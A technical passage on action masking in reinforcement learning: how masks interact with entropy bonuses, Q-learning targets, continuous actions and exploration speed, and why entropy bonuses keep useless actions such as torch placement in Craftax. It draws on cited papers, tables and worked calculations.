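
The entropy bonus that encourages exploration is proportional to the policy's entropy:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

With masking, the sum in the entropy bonus should use the masked probabilities. *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works through the PPO objective with a mask and finds that the bonus becomes the entropy over the allowed actions only. The formula for the advantage stays the same.

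If a program mistakenly computes the entropy bonus from the unmasked probabilities, the network can receive a large bonus without exploring. For example, suppose the mask excludes 12 of 17 actions, and the network gives equal scores to those 12 and one allowed action, and very low scores to the other four. The unmasked entropy is about $\log 13 \approx 2.56$, or 90% of the maximum. But the masked policy almost always takes the same action, so its entropy is close to zero.

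Correct masking also lowers the maximum entropy bonus, from $\log 17 \approx 2.83$ with all 17 of Craftax-Classic's actions to $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ with five. A bonus weight tuned for the full game may therefore be unsuitable for a heavily masked skill.

### How large a penalty

Some programs replace an excluded action's score with minus infinity instead of a large negative number. This is the default in PyTorch's *MaskedCategorical*, a ready-made component for masked choices. In theory, a finite penalty always leaves the excluded action a tiny probability, as *Dynamic Interval Restrictions on Action Spaces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes. But with a penalty of −100,000,000, a computer rounds that probability to exactly zero as long as some allowed action has an ordinary score.

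If the penalty is small, the agent can still take the excluded action, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to check that action's probability. If three allowed actions have scores of 1 and the excluded one gets −10, its probability is about 0.0000056. The agent would still take it roughly 5,600 times in a billion steps, which is a normal length for a training run in Craftax.

The choice between a finite penalty and minus infinity also matters when a faulty mask excludes every action. With a finite penalty, all the scores become equal, so softmax gives every action the same probability and the agent picks a forbidden one without warning. With minus infinity, the probabilities are undefined, and the program will probably crash or produce obviously invalid output. A crash is usually better if the mask is supposed to guarantee that the agent avoids forbidden actions.

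A mask that uses minus infinity can also make training fail. In *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020), an agent with such a mask quickly earned high rewards, but its training collapsed after about 1.5 million steps. The network had put all its probability on an invalid action, so masking left it with no action to choose. Training with a softer mask stayed stable. The paper's explanation suggests that the program applied the mask after the valid actions' probabilities had rounded to zero. Masking the raw scores before softmax would avoid this, because the valid actions would keep their finite scores and softmax would compare only those.

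The agent also needs the mask during testing. SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, the documentation for the same open-source program, states that the standard evaluation functions won't evaluate a masked model properly and that users need special versions of them.

### Actions with several parts

Craftax has a simple list of actions, but an order in μRTS has eight parts, including which unit to command, what it should do and which unit to attack. On the largest map, these parts can be combined in about three billion ways. Huang and Ontañón's network produces 1,188 scores, divided among the eight parts, instead of one score for each combination. The agent then draws each part separately.

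Masking each part of an action separately takes little computation but is less precise. Such masks can exclude a particular unit or a type of order, but they can't exclude a combination, such as a worker attacking, while leaving both the worker and the attack order available. Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of unit and the choice of target, so their agents could still give invalid orders. To exclude combinations, the agent would have to choose the parts one after another, with the mask for each part depending on the earlier choices.

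### Masks in Q-learning

Some algorithms learn the value of each action instead of learning probabilities directly. The best known is Q-learning, in which $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. After each step, it moves its estimate towards a target, which is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

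The mask has to appear in both places. The agent must choose among allowed actions, and the target must use the best allowed action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a' :\, m(s',a')=1} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ is the reward, and $s'$ is the next state.

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with applying the mask only when the agent chooses an action. In its example, an agent at a fork can take an upper or a lower path. The upper path leads to a reward of 3, but only through an unsafe state that the mask forbids. A safe exit from the upper path leads to a reward of 1. The lower path is safe and leads to a reward of 2.

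Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. When it reaches the unsafe state, the mask blocks the way, and the agent gets only 1. If the mask is also applied to the target, the upper path has a value of only 1, so the agent takes the lower path and gets 2. Kalweit and colleagues also tested both versions on lane changes in simulated motorway driving, and masking the target again gave better results.

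This problem should not arise for actions the task never requires. If excluding a set of actions does not lower the best achievable return from any state, the best allowed action is always as good as the best action overall, so the masked and unmasked targets agree once the values are correct. But the values start out as guesses, and an agent that never takes the excluded actions never corrects its guesses about them. Suppose making a sword is excluded, and a network initially values it at 5 in some state where no action is really worth more than 2. An unmasked target will keep using the 5, and the error will spread to the states that lead to this one.

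*β-DQN* (2025) gives some theoretical support for masking the target. It proves that, with a finite table of states and actions, the masked update converges to a single set of values, the best obtainable from the actions the agent has explored. The theorem does not cover neural networks, but the reason for excluding value estimates of untried actions still applies.

PPO also learns values, but it doesn't need to mask them. Its value network estimates the average return from a state under the current policy, without taking a maximum over actions. Since the agent collects its experience with the mask applied, the estimate already reflects the mask.

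### Continuous actions

A robot's action is often a set of numbers, such as the force to apply at each joint. The policy usually draws these numbers from a bell curve whose centre and width are outputs of the network. There is no list of scores to mask, so the designer must specify a region of allowed actions instead.

In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024) propose three ways to keep an agent's actions within an allowed region. All three require the region to be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two actions in the region stays inside it.

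The ray mask shrinks the whole action space into the allowed region. It draws a line from the region's centre $c$ through the action $a$ and moves the action inwards along it:

$$a' = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{allowed}}(a)}{\lambda_{\text{full}}(a)}\,(a - c)$$

The two $\lambda$ terms are the distances from the centre to the edge of the allowed region and to the edge of the full space, measured along that line. For example, if actions run from −1 to 1 and only those from 0 to 0.5 are allowed, the centre is 0.25. An action of 1 becomes 0.5, −1 becomes 0, and 0.6 becomes about 0.37.

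The generator mask works when the set of allowed actions is a zonotope, a shape, such as a regular hexagon, made by stretching and flattening a cube, possibly one with many dimensions. Instead of picking an action directly, the policy picks a point $a$ in the cube, and the formula $a' = c + Ga$ turns it into an allowed action. The vector $c$ is the zonotope's center, and the matrix $G$ describes its shape.

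The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of a mask on a list. It cuts off the part of the bell curve outside the allowed region and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\int_{\text{allowed}} \pi(\tilde a \mid s)\, d\tilde a} \quad \text{for allowed } a, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

These methods require different updates. The ray mask can use the original policy's gradient unchanged, because the shrinking doesn't depend on the network's parameters. For the generator mask, Stolz and colleagues derive a separate gradient. With the distributional mask, the correct gradient includes the integral, which changes with the policy. For a list of actions, the corresponding term is a short sum that can be calculated exactly. The integral is hard to differentiate, and Stolz and colleagues treat it as a constant, which amounts to naive masking.

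The masks were tested with PPO on four control tasks. In Seeker, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a quadrotor drone, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot learns to walk with a limit on its total power. The comparison also included a method called replacement, which swaps each forbidden action for a random allowed one. The table gives average returns after training, and higher is better.

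| | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | about 8% |
| No mask | −71.03 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.19 |
| Replacement | −60.21 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 234.93 |
| Ray mask | −20.45 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,941.82 |
| Generator mask | 18.60 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,443.62 |
| Distributional mask | −13.66 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Every mask did better than no mask, but on the drone tasks replacement did about as well as masking. On those tasks, keeping the agent out of the forbidden region seems to have mattered more than the method used to do so. Masking had a clearer advantage on Seeker and Walker2D, although results there varied a lot between runs.

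Walker2D, the only one of the four with a static mask, has an enormous gap because the environment ended the episode whenever the robot exceeded the power limit. More than 92% of possible actions exceeded it, so the unmasked agent got almost no practice at walking. When Stolz and colleagues removed the limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, though it used forbidden actions nearly all the time. The mask therefore made learning possible under the limit, but the robot walked no better than it did with neither mask nor limit.

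The masks also increase computing time. On Walker2D, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as with no mask, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long, because drawing from a cut-off bell curve in six dimensions requires many small random steps, so Stolz and colleagues left it out.

A follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025), addresses both weaknesses of the distributional mask. Its method estimates the integral by replacing the allowed region with a box, for which an exact formula exists. To draw an action, it first samples from the ordinary bell curve and discards forbidden results, switching to the slower random steps only after a fixed number of failures (100 in the paper's timing test). The paper also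 shows how to handle regions made of several separate pieces and how to use the method with soft actor-critic, another common learning algorithm.

The new experiments show that the correct update can matter a lot. In two- and three-dimensional versions of Seeker, agents that ignored the integral mostly failed to learn, while agents with the better estimates succeeded in 2D and earned higher returns in 3D. On the drone task, however, PPO with a many-sided allowed region did slightly better when it ignored the integral than when it estimated it. The most accurate estimate also wasn't always the best for learning. An estimate based on a box drawn around the region often gave the highest returns despite larger errors, perhaps because the more accurate estimates became numerically unstable when the allowed region was small.

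*Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) also discards forbidden samples, and it encourages the agent to stay in states where many actions are allowed, which reduces the number of wasted draws. There is still no fixed limit on how many draws the agent may need to get an allowed action.

For masks derived from task specifications, finding the region of allowed actions is the harder problem. A recipe can show that a task doesn't need a sword, but not which combinations of joint forces a robot can do without. In three of the four control tasks, Stolz and colleagues had to compute the region from a model of how the system moves, and they describe obtaining it as a major challenge in practice.

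## How much masking speeds up learning

Until an agent receives its first reward, it has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random. A mask can shorten the search for that reward by leaving fewer actions to try. Suppose the only way to earn a reward is to take one particular sequence of five actions. With the 17 actions of Craftax-Classic, an agent choosing at random needs $17^5$ attempts on average, or about 1.42 million. If a mask leaves eight actions at each step, the average falls to $8^5$, or 32,768.

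| Actions allowed | Average attempts | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (no mask) | 1,419,857 | |
| 14 (no swords) | 537,824 | 2.6 times |
| 10 (mask for the whole diamond task) | 100,000 | 14 times |
| 8 | 32,768 | 43 times |
| 5 (mask for collecting wood) | 3,125 | 454 times |

Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the agent must choose the correct one of two actions at each of $H$ steps. An agent that explores at random needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes to do so.

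In most tasks, some wrong actions don't ruin the attempt. In Craftax-Classic, for example, trying to make a sword without materials only wastes a step. Suppose that all nine actions excluded by the mask only waste a step, and that the seven other wrong actions ruin the attempt. The agent then needs 32,768 attempts on average with or without the mask, but each attempt takes 17/8 times as many steps without it. The mask makes the search about 2.1 times faster however long the sequence is, rather than 43 times faster. A mask therefore helps exploration most when it removes actions that undo progress, such as spending wood on a sword when the agent needs it for a pickaxe.

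### Agents that explore efficiently

An agent can also explore by keeping count of what it has tried and favouring actions it knows little about. Theorists measure the benefit by regret, the total reward an agent misses while learning, compared with an agent that plays perfectly from the start. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) compares this approach with random exploration in Q-learning. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, an agent that explores at random can keep losing reward for about $A^{H/2}$ steps. If it gets a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, the main term in its regret grows only with the square root of $A$.

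Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, give the sharpest bound of this kind. Over a large number of episodes $K$, in an environment with $S$ states, their algorithm's expected regret is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

*Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) proves a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in every environment. Cutting the number of actions from 17 to 8 divides both bounds by $\sqrt{17/8}$, or about 1.5.

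The mask reduces training time, measured in episodes, by a somewhat larger factor of about 2.1. Dividing the bound by $K$ gives an average regret per episode of $\sqrt{H^3SA/K}$, so the number of episodes needed to reach a given average is proportional to $A$.

These bounds apply to the hardest environments and to algorithms that store a separate entry for every state. PPO, which most of the masking experiments use, explores by drawing actions from its policy and doesn't count what it has tried. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) is a closer match because it studies a policy that repeatedly makes a single choice among $n$ actions. If the policy starts with equal probabilities, then after $t$ updates its expected reward is at most $5n^2/t$ below that of the best action. Going from 17 actions to eight would therefore cut the number of updates needed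 to guarantee a given gap by a factor of about 4.5, though the true reduction could be smaller because this is an upper bound.

In these calculations, the same mask speeds up learning by a factor of 1.5 to 43, depending on how the agent explores and what happens when it makes a mistake.

### Masks compared with penalties

Instead of masking an action, a programmer can subtract some reward each time the agent takes it. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in their resource-gathering task in μRTS. The agent picks which unit to command by choosing a square on the map, and usually only two squares hold a unit it can command. On the largest map, a random choice lands on one of them about once in 300 tries. The table gives average returns at the end of training.

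| Map size | Squares with a usable unit | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.3% | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents found their first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the three larger maps, the unmasked agents took between 2,000 and 17,000 steps, which is still early in a run of 500,000 steps, so their main problem was learning to repeat the success. On the 16 × 16 map, the unmasked agent without a penalty was still choosing an unusable square about 185 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. Most of the penalised agents learned to stop choosing unusable squares but gathered almost nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the largest penalty discouraged the agents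 from exploring.

The μRTS mask removes more than 99% of the squares on the largest map, so its results are weak evidence of how much a mask that removes seven of 17 actions would speed up learning.

### Losing an action before it is needed

Zabounidis and colleagues give another reason why agents without masks learn slowly, which they call valid action suppression. Suppose an agent exploring a dungeon can descend only at a staircase. Everywhere else, trying to descend achieves nothing, so training lowers the probability of that action. The network uses the same parameters in all states, so the probability also falls at the staircase, which the agent hasn't reached yet.

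The theorem applies to a policy whose score for action $a$ in state $s$ is $z_a(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w_a$, where the vector $\phi(s)$ represents the state and $w_a$ holds the weights for that action. In a neural network, $\phi(s)$ would be the output of the last hidden layer. For example, if the network represents a corridor as (1, 0) and a staircase as (0.8, 0.6), then an update that lowers the score for descending by 1 in the corridor also lowers it by 0.8 at the staircase.

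Let $s^*$ be a state the agent has not visited, where $a$ is valid. The theorem has two main conditions:

- In every visited state, $a$ is invalid and worse than the best valid action by some margin.
- The description of $s^*$ overlaps with those of the visited states. Formally, $\phi(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}[c(s)\,\phi(s)] > 0$, where $c(s)$ is the probability of $a$ in state $s$ multiplied by the size of its disadvantage there.

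If all $n$ actions start with equal probability and the descriptions stay fixed, then after $T$ updates

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \eta\, \phi(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}[c_\tau(s)\,\phi(s)]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

The decay that Zabounidis and colleagues describe is exponential in $K_T$, which need not grow steadily with the number of updates. Each term in the sum is proportional to the action's current probability in the visited states, so the terms shrink as the action becomes rare.

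An entropy bonus keeps the probability above zero, but the guaranteed minimum can be tiny. For a bonus with weight $\beta$, this minimum is $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$. With a maximum reward of 1 and the settings Huang and Ontañón used, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is $e^{-10{,}000}$.

In the training curves for the full Craftax without masks, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 1/43, or about 0.023, and dropped below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames, until the agent had visited enough staircases to relearn the action. In Corridor-5, a small task from the dungeon-game benchmark MiniHack, the probability of opening a door when next to one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. With masks, both probabilities stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

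The effect on final scores was much smaller. Zabounidis and colleagues trained three kinds of network four times each and reported these average returns:

| Network | Craftax, mask | Craftax, no mask | Craftax-Classic, mask | Craftax-Classic, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.4 | 26.9 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 | 36.7 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| Hybrid with a transformer | 45.6 | 43.9 | 18.9 | 19.2 |

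The mask made no consistent difference in Craftax-Classic. Small differences in return can matter there, because most of the return comes from easy achievements. According to the paper, an increase from 19.8 to 20.5 corresponds to finding a diamond in about 60% of episodes instead of about 20%.

Masking had a clearer effect on training speed in Corridor-5, where the best possible return is about 1. The recurrent network reached that return after 16% of training with a mask and 29% without. The hybrid network reached it after 63% with a mask and 84% without.

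Suppressing an action is harmful when the action is useless now but essential later. Suppressing an action the task never requires does no harm, because the agent should learn to stop using it anyway. Masking sword-making would not protect the action of descending either, because descending would remain available in every corridor and training could still suppress it. The speed-up from masking never-required actions must therefore come from less wasted exploration.

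In an agent that uses one set of action scores for every skill, giving each skill its own mask could partly prevent training on one skill from lowering the scores of actions needed in another. If the agent can't descend while collecting wood, for example, that training doesn't lower the score for descending. In SCALAR, however, each skill has its own upper layers, which should already prevent much of this interference. Within a skill, a static mask doesn't protect the score of an action that is needed only at the end. Crafting an iron pickaxe, for instance, has to stay available throughout the skill that makes one, even though it fails everywhere except near a table and a furnace.

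### The same reward with and without a mask

Few experiments separately test the effect of masking actions that a task never requires. Stolz and colleagues count an action as irrelevant if it is impossible, forbidden by a specification or clearly counterproductive, but the masks in their four control tasks enforced either safety or a power limit.

Potteiger and colleagues come closer, because their language model chooses actions for each subtask, though their masks also remove some actions that would have no effect. To isolate the mask, they compared four agents:

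- One was rewarded only for completing the whole task.
- Another also received a reward for each subtask, but only once.
- A third received its rewards from the behaviour tree, which also penalises the agent for undoing a subtask and rewards it for completing the subtask again.
- The last had the same behaviour-tree rewards plus the masks.

Each agent trained on five families of tasks, three in grid worlds and two with a simulated robot gripper. Each family had a predictable version and one with a 5% chance of accidents, such as the agent dropping a key. The agents rewarded only for the whole task almost never succeeded. In LockedRoom, the hardest family, agents with masks succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, and those without masks at most 70%. Dividing the task into rewarded subtasks therefore seems to have mattered more than the mask, although the mask still gave a useful improvement.

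With the gripper and two possible targets, agents without the mask sometimes did better. Potteiger and colleagues attribute this to the masks ruling out better solutions, but the results of the four training runs overlapped.

They also transferred agents from one grid world to AirSim, a realistic drone simulator, and tested each over 100 episodes. With accidents, the masked agent succeeded 94% of the time and the unmasked agent with the same rewards succeeded 45% of the time. Without accidents, the figures were 97% and 94%. The larger gap may be partly due to chance. The agent with one-off subtask rewards oddly succeeded 57% of the time with accidents and only 5% without them, which suggests that results vary widely between training runs.

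### Removing actions from games

People who train agents to play games often remove controls they consider unnecessary, such as the "sneak" button in Minecraft competitions. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) tested whether this helps.

Kanervisto and colleagues' experiment in the strategy game StarCraft II separates unavailable actions from unnecessary ones. The game has hundreds of basic actions. One agent could choose any of them, and a second had a mask that removed those currently unavailable. A third had the same mask but could use only the actions needed to play the mini-game optimally, which the researchers selected by hand.

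| Mini-game | Masking unavailable actions | Also removing unnecessary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Collect mineral shards | no improvement | no improvement |
| Defeat a small army | no improvement | no improvement |
| Collect minerals and gas | better results | much faster learning |
| Build marines | crucial for learning | much better final results |

In the two economic games, an agent acting at random scored higher before any training when actions the task never requires were removed, as expected if the benefit comes from less wasted exploration. The result also shows that removing these actions can improve on an ordinary mask, though half the games showed no benefit.

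In other games, the effect depended on which actions the experimenters removed. In Obstacle Tower, where the player climbs through randomly generated floors, every agent that could walk backwards learned more slowly than those that couldn't. An agent exploring at random keeps cancelling its forward steps with backward ones, so allowing this one action slows learning a lot.

The result in Doom was the opposite. With the smallest set of buttons, the agent could move forward, turn left and, in the scenario with enemies, attack. That is enough to complete the tasks, since an agent can face right by turning left far enough. But in the harder scenarios, agents did better when they could also turn right, back up and step sideways. These extra buttons therefore don't meet the definition of never-required actions used here, even though agents can complete the tasks without them.

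Kanervisto and colleagues also trained agents on six Atari games. The full Atari controller offers 18 actions, and five of the games have a smaller set containing only the actions they use. Overall, the smaller sets made no clear difference. In the racing game Enduro, agents with all 18 actions did better than those with the minimal nine, even though the other nine don't let the player do anything new. This may be because some of the extra actions duplicate useful ones, so an untrained agent accelerates more often. If so, removing redundant actions can slow learning by making a useful choice less likely at the start.

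Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with only the necessary actions and restoring others once the agent can learn. A static mask makes this easy to try.

### Masks from human knowledge

A mask can also contain advice about which of several useful actions is best. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PPO on three business problems.

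In a car paint shop, the agent rearranges cars before painting to reduce colour changes. It can store each arriving car in one of several lanes or take out the car at the front of a lane. One mask excluded impossible moves. Others required the agent to take out a car of the current colour whenever it could, to send a matching car through an empty lane, or to store cars behind others of the same colour. All the masks together roughly halved the number of colour changes compared with no mask when there were eight lanes of eight spaces, but made almost no difference with two lanes of two spaces.

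The masks also sped up learning. With ten colours and four lanes of four spaces, the agent without a mask needed 500,000 steps to reach a positive reward, while an agent restricted to possible moves earned positive rewards from its first episode. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because each impossible move carried a 10-point penalty and a good move earned only 1 point. Better learning also explains only part of the improvement in the final result, since the masks determined the right choice in many situations.

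In the electricity problem, the agent can either leave the air conditioning on or turn it off for 15 minutes. It may turn it off only three times a day and must keep consumption below 1.24. It finds out whether it succeeded only at the end of the day. An untrained agent that picks each action with equal probability will use up its three chances after about six decisions, or an hour and a half, so it will probably have none left for the peak.

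Stappert and colleagues used a mask that let the agent turn the air conditioning off only when forecast consumption reached a threshold. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded in 100 trials.

| Typical forecast error | No mask | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 31% | 61% |
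| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 34% |

A mask can evidently make a large difference even with only two actions, if taking one of them too early ruins the rest of the episode. But a threshold of 1.2 is so close to the limit of 1.24 that the mask already contains most of the solution. Masking only the actions the task never requires would not help here, because the task requires both actions.

The last problem was deciding how much stock to order. Stappert and colleagues based two masks on a standard rule that tops up stock to a fixed level. The first mask allowed only orders close to the amount given by the rule, and the second allowed only orders at least that large. When each lost sale cost four times as much as storing an item for one period, and delivery times were random, the first mask reduced the average cost from 8.31 to 7.93 and the second reduced it to 8.11. When a lost sale cost the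 same as storage, the agent without a mask did best, with an average cost of 3.27, compared with 3.56 for the first mask and 3.79 for the second. The rule approaches the best possible policy as lost sales become more expensive, but it works less well when they are cheap, and the masks kept the agent from learning to order differently.

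## Removing actions that serve no purpose

A policy may keep taking useless actions long after it has learned its task. This is largely because the entropy bonus rewards randomness, and useless actions that barely reduce the return let the policy stay random.

### Why useless actions survive training

Suppose a task lasts one step, and action $a$ earns an average reward of $r(a)$. With a bonus of weight $\beta$, training maximises

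$$F(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy for a slightly more general version of this problem. Their answer here is

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms, which gives $r(a) = \beta \log \pi^*(a) + \beta \log Z$, and substitute this into the first formula:

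$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so $F$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Without a bonus, training can push the probability of a bad action arbitrarily close to zero. The bonus sets a level below which reducing the probability further no longer improves the objective. That level depends on the gap between the action's reward and the best reward, divided by $\beta$.

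Take five equally good actions and one useless action that is worse by 0.02, with a bonus weight of 0.01. The useless action has a relative weight of $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, against 1 for each of the others, so its probability is $0.135/5.135$, or about 2.6%. The agent takes it about 26 times in 1,000 steps. Other gaps give very different results:

| Gap in reward | Useless actions per 1,000 steps |
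|---|---|
| 0 | 167 |
| 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.02 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 |

So the bonus protects actions that are nearly harmless and does almost nothing for costly ones.

Small probabilities add up when there are many useless actions. If five of the 43 actions in the full Craftax were good in some state and the other 38 were each worse by 0.02, the agent would spend about 51% of its steps there on useless ones. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the underlying problem, which is that the bonus rewards variety in actions even when several lead to the same result. In Craftax, every failed attempt at crafting has the same effect as doing nothing, but the bonus counts each as a separate option. Masking invalid actions would remove most of this waste without requiring any knowledge of the task.

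### Wasted steps in longer tasks

Longer tasks follow the same logic, with action values in place of rewards. O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues (2016), in *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning*, show that policy-gradient training with an entropy bonus in each state settles where

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of the action under the policy itself. Every action keeps a positive probability. The result is exact for a policy stored as a table and at best approximate for a neural network. Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages before each update, which changes how much the bonus counts, so the percentages below are only a rough guide.

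An action that does nothing leaves the agent in the same state one step later. If the rewards still to come have value $V$, the delay reduces it to $\gamma V$, a loss of $(1-\gamma)V$. *SCALAR* uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.01$ for its networks without a transformer. When $V = 2$, the loss is therefore 0.02, as in the example above. If the only reward is 1 and lies 100 steps away, $V$ is about 0.37 and the loss falls to 0.0037. With five good actions, the useless one would then take up about 12% of steps. Useless actions should thus be most common early in a long task, when the reward is far away.

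The transformer version's bonus weight of only 0.002 reduces the incentive to take the useless action, but its $\gamma = 0.999$ also reduces the penalty for delay. With the same reward 100 steps away, the agent would still take the useless action on about 11% of steps.

Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, also count future entropy as part of the return, which can change where the agent goes as well as what it does there. According to *Soft Q(λ)* (2026), the soft maximum these methods use exceeds the ordinary maximum by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. With 17 actions and an entropy weight of 0.01, the entropy bonus could reach 0.028 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that acted at random forever could accumulate about 2.8, more than a single reward of 1. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a toy problem in which counting future entropy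 distorts the values of earlier actions, while PPO learns the correct policy. SCALAR uses PPO, so future entropy probably doesn't cause its useless actions.

### Torches and swords

SCALAR's example of a spurious action is placing torches in the full Craftax, where the goal was to enter the Gnomish Mines. The mines are completely dark, and *CODE-SHARP* (2026), a paper on discovering skills in the same game, explains that an agent can't explore them without placing torches. Torches are useless on the floors above. SCALAR's agents placed them less often than the ordinary agents, but the rate was "not zero".

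The comparison with the ordinary agents is weak evidence about the effect of the entropy bonus. Craftax rewards both making a torch and placing one, and the ordinary agents were trained on all of the game's achievements, so placing a torch earned them reward. The same applies to the swords that most of them made in Craftax-Classic. SCALAR got its sword rates close to zero with the entropy bonus on and no mask, just by not rewarding swords.

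Torches may have persisted when swords did not because placing a torch sacrifices less reward than making a sword. A sword uses up materials that the agent needs for its pickaxes. If replacing them takes 20 steps, the delay reduces the remaining reward by about 18%. For a remaining reward of 1, that loss is 18 times the bonus weight, which makes the action extremely rare. Placing a torch that the agent already holds takes one step. Making the torch uses materials too, but SCALAR's agents skipped iron tools in the full game, so they may have had some to spare.

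The game records an achievement the first time the agent does it in an episode, which also makes rare actions look common. SCALAR's episodes on this task lasted about 1,500 to 2,000 steps. An agent that always had a torch and placed one with probability 0.001 per step would place at least one in 78% of 1,500-step episodes.

SCALAR presents the entropy bonus as the cause but doesn't test this by training without one. Incomplete training could produce the same behaviour. An untrained policy gives each of the 43 actions a probability of about 2.3%, and SCALAR moves on from a skill once it succeeds in 30% of attempts, perhaps before the policy has learned to avoid unnecessary actions. A mask would prevent the torches in either case, but training the same agents with several bonus weights and counting the torches would help to separate the two explanations.

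If the goal lay inside the mines, such as finding a diamond there, the agent would need torches, so a mask for the whole task couldn't exclude making or placing them. Each skill would need its own mask. The masks for the earlier skills could exclude placing torches, as long as one of those skills still allowed the agent to make them.

### Alternatives to a mask

A programmer can also reduce the entropy bonus, penalize the agent for useless actions, or have the trained agent always take its most probable action. The table shows the effect of each method in the example with five good actions. The last column covers the case where the useless action is exactly as good as the others.

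| Method | Useless actions per 1,000 steps, gap 0.02 | The same, gap 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus weight 0.01 | 26 | 167 |
| Bonus weight lowered to 0.002 | 0.009 | 167 |
| Cost of 0.08 for the useless action | 0.009 | 0.07 |
| Most probable action only | 0 | 0 or 1,000, depending on how the tie is broken |
| Mask | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the entropy bonus requires no list of useless actions, so it is useful when the specification isn't trusted. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that the reward lost to the bonus shrinks roughly as $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus and $\Delta$ depends on the problem. Earlier theory showed only that the loss shrinks in proportion to $\beta$. Once $\beta$ is small compared with $\Delta$, a modest reduction in $\beta$ can therefore greatly reduce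 the loss.

Their analysis also shows the limit of this approach. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy approaches the most random of the optimal policies, so it still includes useless actions that don't reduce the return. In Craftax-Classic, for example, a plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and an agent waiting to eat it loses nothing by taking a pointless action in a spare step.

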